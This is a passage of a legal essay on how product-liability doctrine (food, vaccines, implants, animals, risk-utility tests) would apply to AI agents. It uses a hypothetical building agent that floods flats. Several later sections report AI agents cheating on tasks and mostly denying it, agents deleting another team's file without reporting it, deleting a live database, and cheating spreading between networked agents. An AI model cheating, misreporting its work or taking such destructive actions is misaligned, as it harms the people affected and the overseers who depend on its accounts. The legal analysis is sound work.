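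The enchilada probably refers to *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court (Clark)* (1992). Jack Clark injured his throat on a one-inch bone in a chicken enchilada at a California restaurant, and sued for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability. Chief Justice Lucas wrote for a four-to-three majority that adopted the reasonable-expectation test but kept part of the old one. If the object is natural to the food, the diner can sue only for negligent preparation. Strict liability and warranty claims remain available for foreign objects such as glass or wire.

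Michael Berkheimer, however, lost his case in Ohio. He ordered boneless wings, cut each into two or three pieces, and swallowed a bone about 1⅜ inches long, which tore his oesophagus and caused a serious infection. The restaurant had made the wings by cutting boneless chicken breasts into one-inch chunks, and the cook said he touched about 90% of them before they reached customers. In *Berkheimer v. REKM, L.L.C.* (2024), Justice Deters wrote for the majority that no reasonable jury could find negligence, because a diner could have expected a bone in chicken and guarded against it. The majority read "boneless wing" as a cooking style, not a guarantee.

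The Supreme Court of Ohio decided the case four to three. Court News Ohio's *Restaurant Not Responsible for Injury From Bone in Boneless Wing* reports that the dissenters thought a jury should have decided the question, and that parents who give boneless wings to small children don't expect bones. The court refused to reconsider in December 2024, according to its *Case Announcements* (2024).

A developer could use these cases to argue that mistakes are natural to language models, as bones are to chicken. In California, the neighbour would still have a negligence claim even if the argument succeeded. The argument has some force against a customer who bought the agent knowing that language models make mistakes. But the Ohio test also requires that the consumer could have guarded against the danger. A diner can cut up the chicken and chew slowly, but a neighbour can't inspect a valve in someone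 else's flat. The Ohio majority distinguished the bone from lactose or gluten in food sold as free of them, which a diner would neither expect nor be able to detect, and for the neighbour the open valve is closer to that case.

A dispute like the one over "boneless" could arise over the words developers use to market agents, such as "autonomous" and "reliable". A developer that advertises "automatic shut-off" may later argue that this is the name of a feature, not a promise that the valve will close. Three of the seven Ohio judges thought a jury should hear the equivalent argument about chicken, so a developer cannot count on winning with it. *Berkheimer* was a negligence case, so it does not decide how a court should treat a strict liability claim.

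### Drugs and vaccines

Comment k, a note attached to section 402A, covers useful products that "are quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had very serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings. A group of lawsuits over the live polio vaccine, which in rare cases causes polio, depended mostly on those warnings.

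States apply the comment differently. The California Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that it protects all prescription drugs, without weighing the benefits of each one. Many other states decide drug by drug. The hospital in Cunningham's case also relied on the comment, but the Illinois court held that it protects only pure products that are dangerous even when properly prepared, and that blood containing a virus is impure.

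The developer of the building agent could answer that objection, because the flood came from the agent exactly as the developer had prepared it. It would have more trouble meeting the requirement that the product can't be made safe. The interlock would prevent 3,000 of the 4,000 yearly floods, so the comment can't reasonably cover an agent sold without one. The developer would have a better case for the remaining 1,000 floods if nobody could prevent them at an acceptable cost, but it would still have to show that the agent is useful enough to justify them. That may be harder than it was for the rabies vaccine, where the alternative was death, because a caretaker with a list may be able to do the agent's job.

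By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had driven two of its three American makers out of the market. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a no-fault compensation programme paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. An injured person files a claim against the government and does not have to prove a defect or negligence. If the injury appears in an official table and began within a set time after the dose, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The Act caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. Since 2006, the programme has made roughly one award for every million doses distributed.

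In return, the makers received broad protection. An injured person must go through the programme before suing the maker, and cannot bring some kinds of lawsuit at all. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby in 1992, soon after a dose of the combined vaccine. Her claim under the programme failed, and her parents then sued the maker for not selling a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Act rules out all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

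A similar fund could cover floods caused by the building agent. If every agent had the interlock, the remaining 1,000 floods would cost $5 million a year, and a levy of $5 on each of the million runs would pay for them. Neighbours would not have to argue about defects or hire an expert to win $5,000. But the argument for protecting makers from lawsuits is weaker here. Vaccination benefits the child as well as other people, whereas the neighbour gains nothing from the agent upstairs. Vaccine makers were also leaving a market on which public health depended. Congress would need evidence of a similar danger before giving developers similar protection.

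### Implants

Doctors usually can't tell whether a pacemaker inside a patient will work for years or fail without warning. In *Boston Scientific*, a case that led to a ruling by the EU Court of Justice, a manufacturer had warned that one type of pacemaker might fail early. Surgeons replaced the devices of two German patients, and the patients' insurer sued the importer for the cost. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, expert evidence put the risk of early failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level. The company answered that nobody had shown these two pacemakers were faulty.

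The court ruled in 2015 that if products in the same group have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual device is defective. It also ruled that the cost of the replacement surgery was recoverable. The German court that referred the case had thought that patients are entitled to expect almost no margin of error, because early failure could be so dangerous.

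This ruling is the most useful one for someone suing over an agent. It accepts a group's harm rate as proof that every unit in the group is defective, so the neighbour would not have to find a fault specific to the copy that ran that night. But the ruling concerned devices that keep people alive, and a court may require less safety from an agent that could cause a $5,000 flood. The neighbour would also have to show what the normal rate is, and no registry records how often building agents leave valves open.

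English courts considered that question of comparison in two cases about artificial hips. In the first, a steel stem in Anthony Wilkes's left hip broke three years after surgery. The maker, DePuy, had sold nearly 133,000 of these stems and received 26 complaints of fracture, about 0.02% (the judgment misprints the figure as 0.195%). Wilkes had the same kind of stem in his right hip, and it lasted at least seven years. His expert thought the left stem was unsound because the two had performed so differently. The defence expert said the load on a hip also depends on the patient's anatomy, the way they walk and the position of the implant, and the judge preferred her evidence.

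Mr Justice Hickinbottom (2016), in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, found no defect in a hip implant whose stem had broken. He thought Burton's division into standard and non-standard products "unnecessary and undesirable", and said that courts should weigh all the relevant circumstances flexibly. These can include the product's benefits, its cost, how easily the maker could have reduced the risk, its compliance with safety standards, and the warnings. Wilkes's expert had proposed a thicker neck for the stem, but this might have forced surgeons to remove more bone. The thread where the stem broke was useful because it let surgeons fit either a metal or a ceramic head. The judge also held that the maker's warning to surgeons about fractures counted, even though patients never saw it.

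The second case, *Gee v DePuy* (2018), was much larger, with 312 claimants whose artificial hips had a metal ball moving against a metal lining. They said that metal debris had damaged the surrounding tissue, so they needed further surgery. They argued first that the tendency to cause this reaction was itself a defect. Mrs Justice Andrews disagreed. In her judgment, published by The National Archives, she reasoned that all artificial hips shed debris and some patients' immune systems will react to it, so the claimants' argument would make every metal-on-metal hip defective. A known risk of normal use becomes a defect only if it is abnormally high.

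The claimants also argued that this hip was abnormally risky compared with other types. The judge accepted that this would be a defect if they could prove it. After a four-month trial with experts in medicine, engineering and statistics, she could not conclude that the hip was materially more likely than a comparable one to fail within ten years, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018). The UK Supreme Court used the same kind of comparison in 2022 in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics*, a Scottish case about another metal hip, and that claimant also failed to prove a greater risk.

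Andrews discussed a hypothetical drug that has a 1% risk of causing a stroke, which rises to 80% when a patient takes it with a second drug. She concluded that the defect would be the raised risk from the combination, not the drug's ordinary tendency to cause strokes. Similarly, if the floods happen only with old valves, a neighbour living below one can argue that the defect is the agent's inability to work safely with them. The developer would then have to defend the 8% flood rate for those buildings instead of the 0.4% average.

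The cases are less clear about how to express the rate. DePuy's figure was the share of stems that had fractured since they were sold, but the agent's 0.4% is a rate per run. If the risk is the same in every building, about 65% of buildings will flood at least once in five years of weekly runs (1 − 0.996^260). A developer would prefer the rate per run because it sounds small. The rate per building over several years seems fairer to the neighbour, who is exposed to the risk the whole time.

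In other respects, claimants harmed by an agent are better off than the hip patients. Andrews had to estimate failures over ten years from incomplete records, while an expert with access to the agent can run it 10,000 times in a simulator. The judge also noted that if a fridge explodes, it is defective, and the claimant does not have to explain why. More proof is necessary where the harm could have happened even with a product that was safe enough. The neighbour will compare the open valve to the fridge, and the developer will compare it to the hip. The neighbour seems to have the stronger argument, because a hip has to shed debris to work, but an agent can flush pipes without leaving valves open.

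In England, these cases would apply directly only to an agent covered by the 1987 Act, such as one sold inside a control box.

### Animals

Animals resemble AI agents more than blood or hips do because they act, though they are not products in the ordinary sense. A dog may ignore a thousand visitors and bite the next one. Under the general American rule, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for harm from the dangers typical of its kind, so a tiger's keeper can't escape liability by showing that the cage was well built. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind. Otherwise the injured person must prove negligence. Many states go further and make dog owners liable for a first bite.

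The distinction exists because people expect dogs and horses to be mostly harmless and have long found them useful, while someone who keeps a tiger imposes an unusual danger on everybody nearby. The American rule does not protect a person who comes near the animal to get some benefit from it, such as a vet who treats the tiger.

The building agent's case would depend on whether its tendency is abnormal for its kind. If every maker's agent leaves valves open in 40 runs out of 10,000, the tendency is normal and the neighbour has to prove negligence. If competitors' agents do so in only 10, a property manager who knows this would be strictly liable, like someone who keeps a dog they know bites. English law is stricter. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses bolted from a field, probably in fright, and one collided with a car on a main road. The House of Lords held the keepers strictly liable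 under the Animals Act 1971, although any horse might bolt if something frightened it badly enough. An agent that misbehaves only when a valve responds late would be a close parallel.

The animal rules hold the keeper liable, not the breeder, and the keeper's closest counterpart is the deployer. This comparison suits a building agent that the property manager controls completely. It suits a rented agent less well, because the developer keeps some of the control a keeper would have. The developer runs the agent on its own servers, may change it overnight and can switch it off.

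Courts have no authority to treat software as an animal, so the neighbour could use the rules on animals only as an analogy. Those rules do show that courts can deal with unpredictable behaviour by asking whose animal it was and what the keeper knew, without deciding whether one bad act was a defect.

### Why the results differ

Four facts explain much of how courts have judged these products: whether the supplier can reduce the variation, whether the injured person can foresee the danger, who chose to accept the risk, and whether a substitute exists.

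| Product | Can the supplier reduce the variation? | Can the injured person see it coming? | Who chose the risk? | Is there a substitute? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood that nobody can test | Partly, by selecting donors | No | The patient, often without knowing | Rarely | Negligence in the US, strict liability in England |
| Chicken with a bone in it | Yes, by checking or grinding the meat | Often, by eating carefully | The diner | Yes | Depends on what diners expect |
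| Childhood vaccine | Partly | No | The parents | Rarely | US compensation fund |
| Artificial hip | Partly | No | The patient, on a surgeon's advice | Yes, other types of hip | Liability only for an abnormal risk |
| Wild animal | Partly, with a cage | Sometimes | The keeper | Yes, not keeping it | Strict liability |
| Building agent | Yes, with a check or an interlock | No | The property manager | Yes, a caretaker or a timer | Undecided |

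The third question seems to matter most. Judges tend to ask only whether a product was about as safe as others like it when the person at risk also gets the benefit, as with an artificial hip. They are more willing to hold someone liable without proof of carelessness when that person gets the benefit and others bear the risk, as with keeping a tiger. Substitutes also matter, since American legislators protected blood suppliers but not restaurants, even though patients could not see the virus and usually could not refuse the transfusion.

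On all four points, the neighbour's claim is closer to the cases that claimants win. The developer could have fitted an interlock, the neighbour had no warning, the property manager chose the agent, and a caretaker could have done the job. The answer would be different for other agents. For example, a hospital might use an agent to adjust the medication of a patient who has given informed consent, when no human could respond as quickly. That case is much more like the hip cases, and a court would reasonably ask whether the agent was more dangerous than the alternatives. The customers of a company whose coding agent deletes their bookings are in between, because they chose the company but not its tools.

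### Whether it matters that the developer chose the variation

A claimant can object that these comparisons favor developers too much. Viruses occur naturally in blood, but the developer of an agent chooses to sample tokens at random. It could instead set the temperature to zero or pay for slower servers that always give the same answer. On this view, a developer should not get the leniency that the law gives to blood banks.

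The contrast is only partial, because blood suppliers made choices too. Many American hospitals in the 1960s used blood from paid donors, which carried hepatitis far more often than blood from volunteers. Since 1978, federal rules have required labels to show whether the donor was paid. DePuy chose the thread on the stem that broke in Wilkes's hip, and the Ohio restaurant chose to cut its chicken into chunks instead of grinding it. The judge in *Wilkes* treated the ease of avoiding a risk as one circumstance to weigh, not necessarily a decisive one.

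Making the agent deterministic would also help the neighbours only indirectly. Suppose it then failed in 0.4% of buildings instead of 0.4% of runs. If conditions in each building stayed the same, the same 77 or so buildings would flood every week, which is still 4,000 floods a year. Property managers would notice a building that flooded every week and stop using the agent there, so the total would soon fall.

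The objection is stronger if it concerns the harm rather than the randomness. The developer chose to connect a model that sometimes errs to a valve that can flood a building, without adding an interlock. A blood bank in 1960 had no comparable way to protect a patient from an infected bag. The comparison with blood therefore fits the 1,000 floods that would happen even with an interlock much better than the 3,000 that an interlock would have prevented.

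## Applying the risk-utility test to a range of possible actions

A neighbour who says that the developer should have fitted an interlock is claiming a design defect. Many American courts decide such claims with the risk-utility test, which weighs the risk that a safer design would remove against its added expense and lost usefulness. Courts developed the test on products like cars and lathes, where a change in design usually has a similar effect every time. A change to an agent shifts the chances of many different actions, so a court has to add up the change's effects over many runs.

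### The Hand formula and section 2(b)

The weighing comes from negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

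Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to be the reduction in the probability of harm. The interlock cuts the chance of a flood from 0.4% to 0.1% per run, and a flood costs $5,000, so the interlock saves an average of 0.003 × $5,000, or $15 a run. It costs $6 million a year over a million runs, or $6 a run. The software check saves $7.50 a run and costs $2. Both safeguards pass the test, and the interlock is worth its extra cost because it saves $7.50 more per run than the check and costs $4 more.

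Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement brings this comparison into product liability by requiring a reasonable alternative design. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the official comments direct courts to compare the two designs from a reasonable person's viewpoint. The alternative must be technologically feasible, but the claimant doesn't have to build a prototype. The court must also consider the alternative's overall safety, not just whether it would have been safer in the claimant's accident, and this requirement matters a great deal for agents.

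Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, defend its requirement of a reasonable alternative design in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that it was already the majority position in the case law and that consumer expectations can't work as a test on their own. Keating, in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, replies that the courts were deeply divided, and that the American Law Institute chose a negligence rule but presented it as a summary of existing law. Current law gives Keating some support. Clune, in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, counts 16 of 51 jurisdictions that combine a risk-utility test with a required alternative design, which is the largest single group but less than a third of the total.

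### Consumer expectations as a test of design

The main alternative to the risk-utility test is the consumer expectations test, which asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California combined the two in a case about a high-lift loader. In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the loader's regular operator and raising lumber on sloping ground when the load began to tip. Other workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that extend to steady a machine). The manufacturer's experts answered that seat belts would make it harder to get out in an emergency. The jury found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two.

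The California Supreme Court reversed that verdict in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) because the trial judge had told the jury that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous". The court held that a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways. The first is to show that the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. The second is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Meeting consumers' expectations is no defence under the second test, so a developer couldn't escape liability by showing that every property manager expected some floods.

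Sixteen years later, in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the California Supreme Court narrowed the first part, the consumer expectations test. Terri Soule had injured her ankles in a collision, and blamed the way a front wheel had broken loose and crushed the floor of her car. The court held that jurors may use the test only when everyday experience shows how safely a product should have performed, and that experts may not tell them what an ordinary consumer should expect. In other cases, jurors must weigh risks and benefits.

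The consumer expectations test can apply even to a complicated product. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), a California appeals court held that a jury might be able to apply it to an air bag in a frontal collision. Few drivers know how an air bag works, but most have an idea of when it should inflate. A judge could reasonably accept either side's argument about the valve. The neighbour could similarly argue that nobody needs to understand a language model to expect that software told to shut off the water will do so. The developer could answer that jurors don't know how often such software fails, and that experts should decide whether 40 failures in 10,000 runs is too many.

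Clune's 2024 survey shows how much depends on where the flood happens.

| Rule for design claims | Where | What the flooded neighbour must show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-utility, with a reasonable alternative design | 16 jurisdictions, including Texas, Georgia, Michigan and Ohio | That the check or the interlock was a reasonable alternative |
| Consumer expectations | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont | That the agent was less safe than people expect |
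| Either test, as the claimant chooses | Alaska, Hawaii, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington | Either of the above |
| Either test, but consumer expectations only in simple cases | California, Arizona, Colorado, Florida | Usually that the risks outweigh the benefits |

The other 19 states use variations. Illinois lets both sides present what they like, but the jury gets only a risk-utility instruction once either side introduces an alternative design. Maryland normally uses the consumer expectations test but switches to risk-utility if the claim is about a malfunction, which could cover most claims about agents. The rules also change. Pennsylvania courts expressly declined to adopt the 1998 Restatement, and Florida rejected the risk-utility test in 2015 before an appeals court brought it back in 2020.

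### One action or the whole policy

In machine learning, an agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, including the probability it gives to each. One action flooded the neighbour's flat, but the developer chose a policy that leads to that action in 40 runs out of 10,000. A court could apply the Hand formula to the action or the policy, with very different results.

Applying the formula to the single action makes the developer liable for every flood. Closing the valve would have cost nothing and leaving it open risked $5,000, so B is less than P × L each time, even if the agent has an interlock. A court would judge a human caretaker this way, which is fair because the caretaker was standing next to the valve and could have turned it. But nobody at the developer was making a decision at that moment. B has to be the burden of something the defendant could have done, and the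 developer could only have trained the model differently, added a safeguard, limited the agent's powers or declined to sell it. Each of these changes the agent's policy, and so affects other runs.

The risk-utility test should therefore apply to the policy. The wording of section 2(b) supports this, since it concerns the adoption of a different design, and so does the comment on overall safety. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, proposing that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care in order to examine the human choices behind the machine's conduct.

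The consumer expectations test focuses on the single action, because people form expectations about what a product will do when they need it. Under that test in Vermont, the neighbour can argue mostly about what the agent did on the night of the flood, while under the risk-utility test in Texas, the neighbour must argue about how it behaves over a million runs. A court that judges design by the agent's average performance takes the Texas approach and adds a benchmark for that average.

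Judging the policy has a real drawback, because it can seem to reduce the person harmed to part of a total. If the interlock isn't worth its price, the neighbour's flood counts as an acceptable result of flushing everybody else's pipes. The same is true of ordinary products, because a car without a costly safety feature also injures identifiable people. Someone who finds that intolerable probably objects to making liability depend on a defect at all.

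A developer may also count the wrong benefits. Suppose the agent saves property managers $50 million a year in wages and causes $20 million of floods. The agent as a whole is worth having, but that doesn't justify leaving out an interlock that costs $6 million and saves $15 million. Clune notes that some courts have weighed a product's total costs and benefits, while others have weighed only those of the missing safety feature. Only the second method determines whether the interlock is worth fitting. For the same reason, the court needs to consider every task that the proposed change would affect, but it can ignore tasks such as booking plumbers, which a valve interlock wouldn't affect.

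### A patch can move the harm elsewhere

Some changes to an agent affect its behaviour in nearly every task. Suppose the neighbour's expert proposes adding an instruction to "close every valve before finishing", which would have prevented this flood. In another building, the same instruction might lead the agent to close the valve that feeds the sprinklers, or to cut off the heating in January so that the pipes freeze and burst. Replaying this flood with the new instruction would not reveal those harms, so the expert has to test the altered agent across all the buildings and tasks that the instruction would affect.

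Some evidence suggests that instructions can backfire. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of security exercises, and the strictest wording cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. In four models, though, cheating increased. Chance might explain some of those increases, because the study's 1,518 runs amount to only one for each combination of model, exercise and wording. A court could still rely on the study for the modest point that a patch's average effect doesn't establish its effect on a particular agent.

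Testing a patch also takes more runs than measuring a harm rate, because the estimates for both versions have sampling error. Suppose an expert runs the original and patched agents 10,000 times each and finds 40 floods with the original and 25 with the patch. The difference is 0.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.08, so it is borderline statistically significant. Rare side effects are even harder to detect. If the patch caused a $100,000 accident once in 10,000 runs on average, it would add $10 million of harm a year, more than the $7.5 million it saved by preventing floods. A 10,000-run test would miss that accident about 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000).

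A claimant has a practical reason to propose safeguards outside the model. An expert can use drawings and a few hundred trials to predict what a device on a valve will do, but nobody can confidently predict what a retrained model will do until it has been trained.

### The interlock that blocks good runs

Even a simple device can have side effects. Suppose the interlock also stops one run in 100 that would have gone well, and each of these stops costs $1,000 because the building has no water until a plumber resets the interlock. With 10,000 such stops a year, the interlock's annual cost rises by $10 million to $16 million. It prevents $15 million of harm, so it is no longer a reasonable alternative design. The check still is, because it costs $2 million and prevents $7.5 million of harm.

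| Alternative design | Cost of the safeguard | Cost of blocked runs | Harm avoided | Net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | $2 million | none | $7.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Interlock that blocks no good runs | $6 million | none | $15 million | $9 million |
| Interlock that blocks 1 good run in 100 | $6 million | $10 million | $15 million | −$1 million |

The agent sold without any safeguard would still have a defective design, but only because it lacked the check. If the check had been included, 2,500 neighbours a year would have no design claim against the developer.

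The result depends heavily on a few estimates, most of which will come from the developer. If a blocked run costs $800 instead of $1,000, the interlock costs $14 million instead of $16 million and passes. Rare but serious injuries could also change the result. If one flood in 10,000 killed somebody, and the jury valued a life at $10 million, preventing 3,000 floods would be worth another $3 million, and the interlock would pass with $18 million in benefits against $16 million in costs. A court should be wary of a calculation as close as $16 million in costs against $15 million in benefits, and should ask for the repair invoices behind it.

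The result also depends on what a safeguard is compared with. If the interlock blocks one good run in 200, it costs $11 million in total. It is better than no safeguard, since it prevents $15 million of harm, but worse than the check, because the extra $9 million of cost brings only $7.5 million of extra savings. A developer that fitted nothing would argue that the check was the only reasonable alternative. The neighbour would argue that the interlock was also better than what the developer actually sold. The outcome for the 1,500 households a year whose floods only the interlock would have prevented depends on which argument succeeds. The developer's position seems sounder if the test is meant to describe what a careful company would have done, since such a company would have stopped at the check. But it lets a company that took no care benefit from the choice a careful company would have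 made.

The best alternative may be one that neither side first proposed. If all the floods happen in the 5% of buildings with old valves, the developer could fit interlocks only there. Assuming the cost of the devices falls in proportion, they would cost $300,000. If the interlock still blocks one run in 100 in those buildings, the 500 blocked runs would add $500,000. For $800,000 a year, the developer would prevent the same $15 million of harm. The interlock looked unreasonable on average because the calculation included 18,000 buildings that didn't need it. The neighbour's lawyer should find out where the floods happen before accepting the developer's cost figures.

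These sums treat a dollar lost by a property manager and a dollar lost by a neighbour as equal. But the managers who suffer from blocked runs also benefit from the agent, and the neighbours don't, so a jury may feel that the neighbours' losses should count for more. The risk-utility formula can't take that into account, but the consumer expectations test can, at least if the court includes the neighbours' expectations.

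### Which yardstick to use

Section 2(b) compares one design with another, although developers will want to compare the agent with a careful human. The neighbour is also unlikely to succeed by proposing a caretaker as the alternative design, because courts are generally reluctant to accept a different kind of product, or no product at all, as the reasonable alternative. The comparison with a human fits better in the negligence claim against the property manager, who chose between an agent and a caretaker.

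Rival agents are better evidence, because they show what other companies found feasible. In Barker's case, the manufacturer pointed out that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers. But its expert conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model, which suggests that fitting them was possible. Following industry practice still isn't a complete defence, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. For that reason, Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that tugboats without working radios were unfit for sea, even though few owners supplied radios.

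The same could be true of AI companies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. If every rival has the same fault, comparing an agent only with its rivals would make the fault look like normal performance.

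The most informative comparison is between the agent and the same agent with a safeguard. An expert can give both versions the same buildings and tasks, and any difference in results beyond chance comes from the safeguard. This comparison closely fits section 2(b). But because both versions use the same underlying model, it can't show that the developer could have started with a much better one. A claimant who suspects that will also need figures on other models.

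### What Gray Swan's figures can prove

Such figures now exist for cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

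The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. At least one company has nearly eliminated cheating on these tasks, so language models don't inevitably cheat on them. That would undermine a developer's claim that nobody could have done better. Once the figures are published, a company that builds agents on the models that cheat most will also find it hard to claim that it couldn't have known about the problem.

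These figures prove much less about whether a particular agent's design was defective. Smaller gaps between models may be due to chance, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also leave out each model's price, speed and usefulness, which the risk-utility test weighs against its risks. And they cover only one kind of misconduct. On a separate test of how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, Google's newest models were among the strongest. An alternative design has to be safer overall, so a claimant can't rely only on the test in which the defendant does worst.

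Cheating rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer's agents might therefore cheat much more often when they work in teams than the tracker shows for the same model. A court would want tests under conditions like the deployer's, but nobody has published a cheating rate for agents that flush pipes.

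A rival model's low cheating rate can be stronger evidence against a company that builds an agent on a rented model than against a company that trains its own. The trainer can't adopt a rival's training methods, which are usually secret, so the rival's low rate shows only that some better method exists. A company that rents its model may be able to switch suppliers as an ordinary design choice. If a model that cheats in 1% of runs costs 20 cents more per task than one that cheats in 50%, the claimant can point to a specific alternative and its cost. The builder might answer that the cheaper model did the rest of the job better, but it would have to produce tests to show this.

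Comparing models from the same company is also useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. This suggests that Anthropic could achieve the lower rate by the time it released Opus 5.5, but doesn't show whether it could have done so when it released Opus 5.

### Approval steps, permissions and randomness

A claimant can propose that a person should approve the agent's actions. Suppose a caretaker has to confirm each shutdown, at a cost of $3 in staff time per run, or $3 million a year. Since the floods cost $20 million, this approval pays for itself if caretakers catch at least 15% of the open valves. To do better than the software check, they would have to catch about 43%.

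They might not, because someone who sees 249 good shutdowns for every bad one may start tapping "approve" without looking. The proposal therefore has to specify how the approval works, since walking to the valve and pressing a button on a phone differ greatly in both protection and cost. An approval step that people complete without checking has little value except to the developer, which can blame the caretaker who pressed the button.

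Requiring approval makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. In the PocketOS case, a confirmation step would have added almost no burden, because few routine tasks involve deleting a live database and its backups. The risk-utility case for that step is very strong, although it is partly a case against the hosting provider.

Limits on permissions have a similar advantage, since they work whatever the model decides. In Gray Swan's storage example, an agent that could delete only its own team's files could not have removed the other team's. Developers and deployers can usually say in advance exactly which actions a limit rules out, so it is comparatively easy to prove that the limit would have worked. But limits make agents less useful. A building agent that can't open more than one valve at a time will cause smaller floods, although it may be too slow in an emergency that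 needs several open at once.

The case for reducing randomness depends on why the floods happen. Suppose an old valve is slow to reply, and the agent gives a 92% probability to waiting and trying again and an 8% probability to moving on. At temperature zero it would always wait, and the floods would nearly stop with almost no downside. The developer's choice of temperature would then be a strong example of a design defect. But suppose that when the reply is very late, the agent gives a 60% probability to moving on. At temperature zero it would always move on, making a probable flood certain. Only tests at both settings can show which case applies. Lower randomness may also make the agent worse at tasks where a second attempt succeeds because it differs from the first, and the comparison should count those failures too.

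### Proof when only the developer holds the model

The neighbour can't alter the developer's model or run a patched version without the developer's cooperation. In states that require claimants to show an alternative design, this could defeat a good claim. Claimants don't need a prototype, though, so an expert can describe an interlock and cite trials on similar valves. A claimant can also use disclosure to request the versions that the developer tested and rejected, its engineers' proposals for safeguards, and its reasons for turning them down. An email that prices the check at $2 million would be stronger evidence than most expert reports. A judge can order access to the model for testing, under conditions that protect trade secrets.

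*Barker* deals with the problem by placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In *McCabe*, Honda failed to end the case early partly because it had produced no evidence on the risks and benefits of its air bag. Who bears the burden matters most when the figures are close or uncertain. If nobody can say whether a blocked run costs $800 or $1,000, the neighbour would probably lose the interlock claim in Texas but might win it in California.

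Some states don't require claimants to prove an alternative design. Clune describes a 1987 Nebraska ruling, *Rahmig v. Mosley Machinery*, which removed the requirement because it would restore the burden that strict liability was supposed to lift. She also cites Rhode Island's courts, which reasoned that manufacturers know more about their products than claimants do. Both arguments are stronger for a model on the developer's own servers than for a machine that the claimant's expert can take apart. The difference between states may matter less in practice, since Clune reports that claimants almost always introduce an alternative design even where it isn't required, probably because jurors want to know what the company should have done.

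### The date of the design

Under Section 2 of the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution. If a developer sold the agent inside a control box in January and engineers invented a workable interlock in March, the lack of an interlock is not a defect when the flat floods in May. A rented agent has no such obvious date, so a court could choose the day the property manager subscribed, the day of the last update, or the night of the flood.

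For software changes, the night of the flood seems the best date for applying the test, because the developer was still supplying the agent and could have added the check for every customer that morning. The developer should have a reasonable time to test a change first, since patches can cause new faults. Fitting a hardware interlock requires somebody to visit 19,000 buildings, so a court might instead apply the test as of the date of installation, and then ask separately whether fitting the device later would still have cost less than the harm it would prevent.

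Developers often fix a fault soon after an accident, and claimants want to show the jury the fix. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars them from using it to prove a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from making repairs. A claimant can still use the fix to show that a precaution was feasible, if the developer disputes that. California courts don't apply their state's version of the rule to strict product liability claims. This issue will come up regularly with AI agents, which may be updated several times between the accident and the trial.

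The rule doesn't cover versions released before the accident, and these can be the claimant's best evidence. Suppose the agent caused 25 floods in 10,000 runs in March, and an update in April raised that to 40. The March version is an alternative design that the developer had already tested and sold, so the developer can't call it impracticable, and going back to it would have cost little. The developer would have to argue that the update's improvements to safety or usefulness on other tasks were worth more than the $7.5 million a year that the extra floods cost.

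## Judging whether the warnings were adequate

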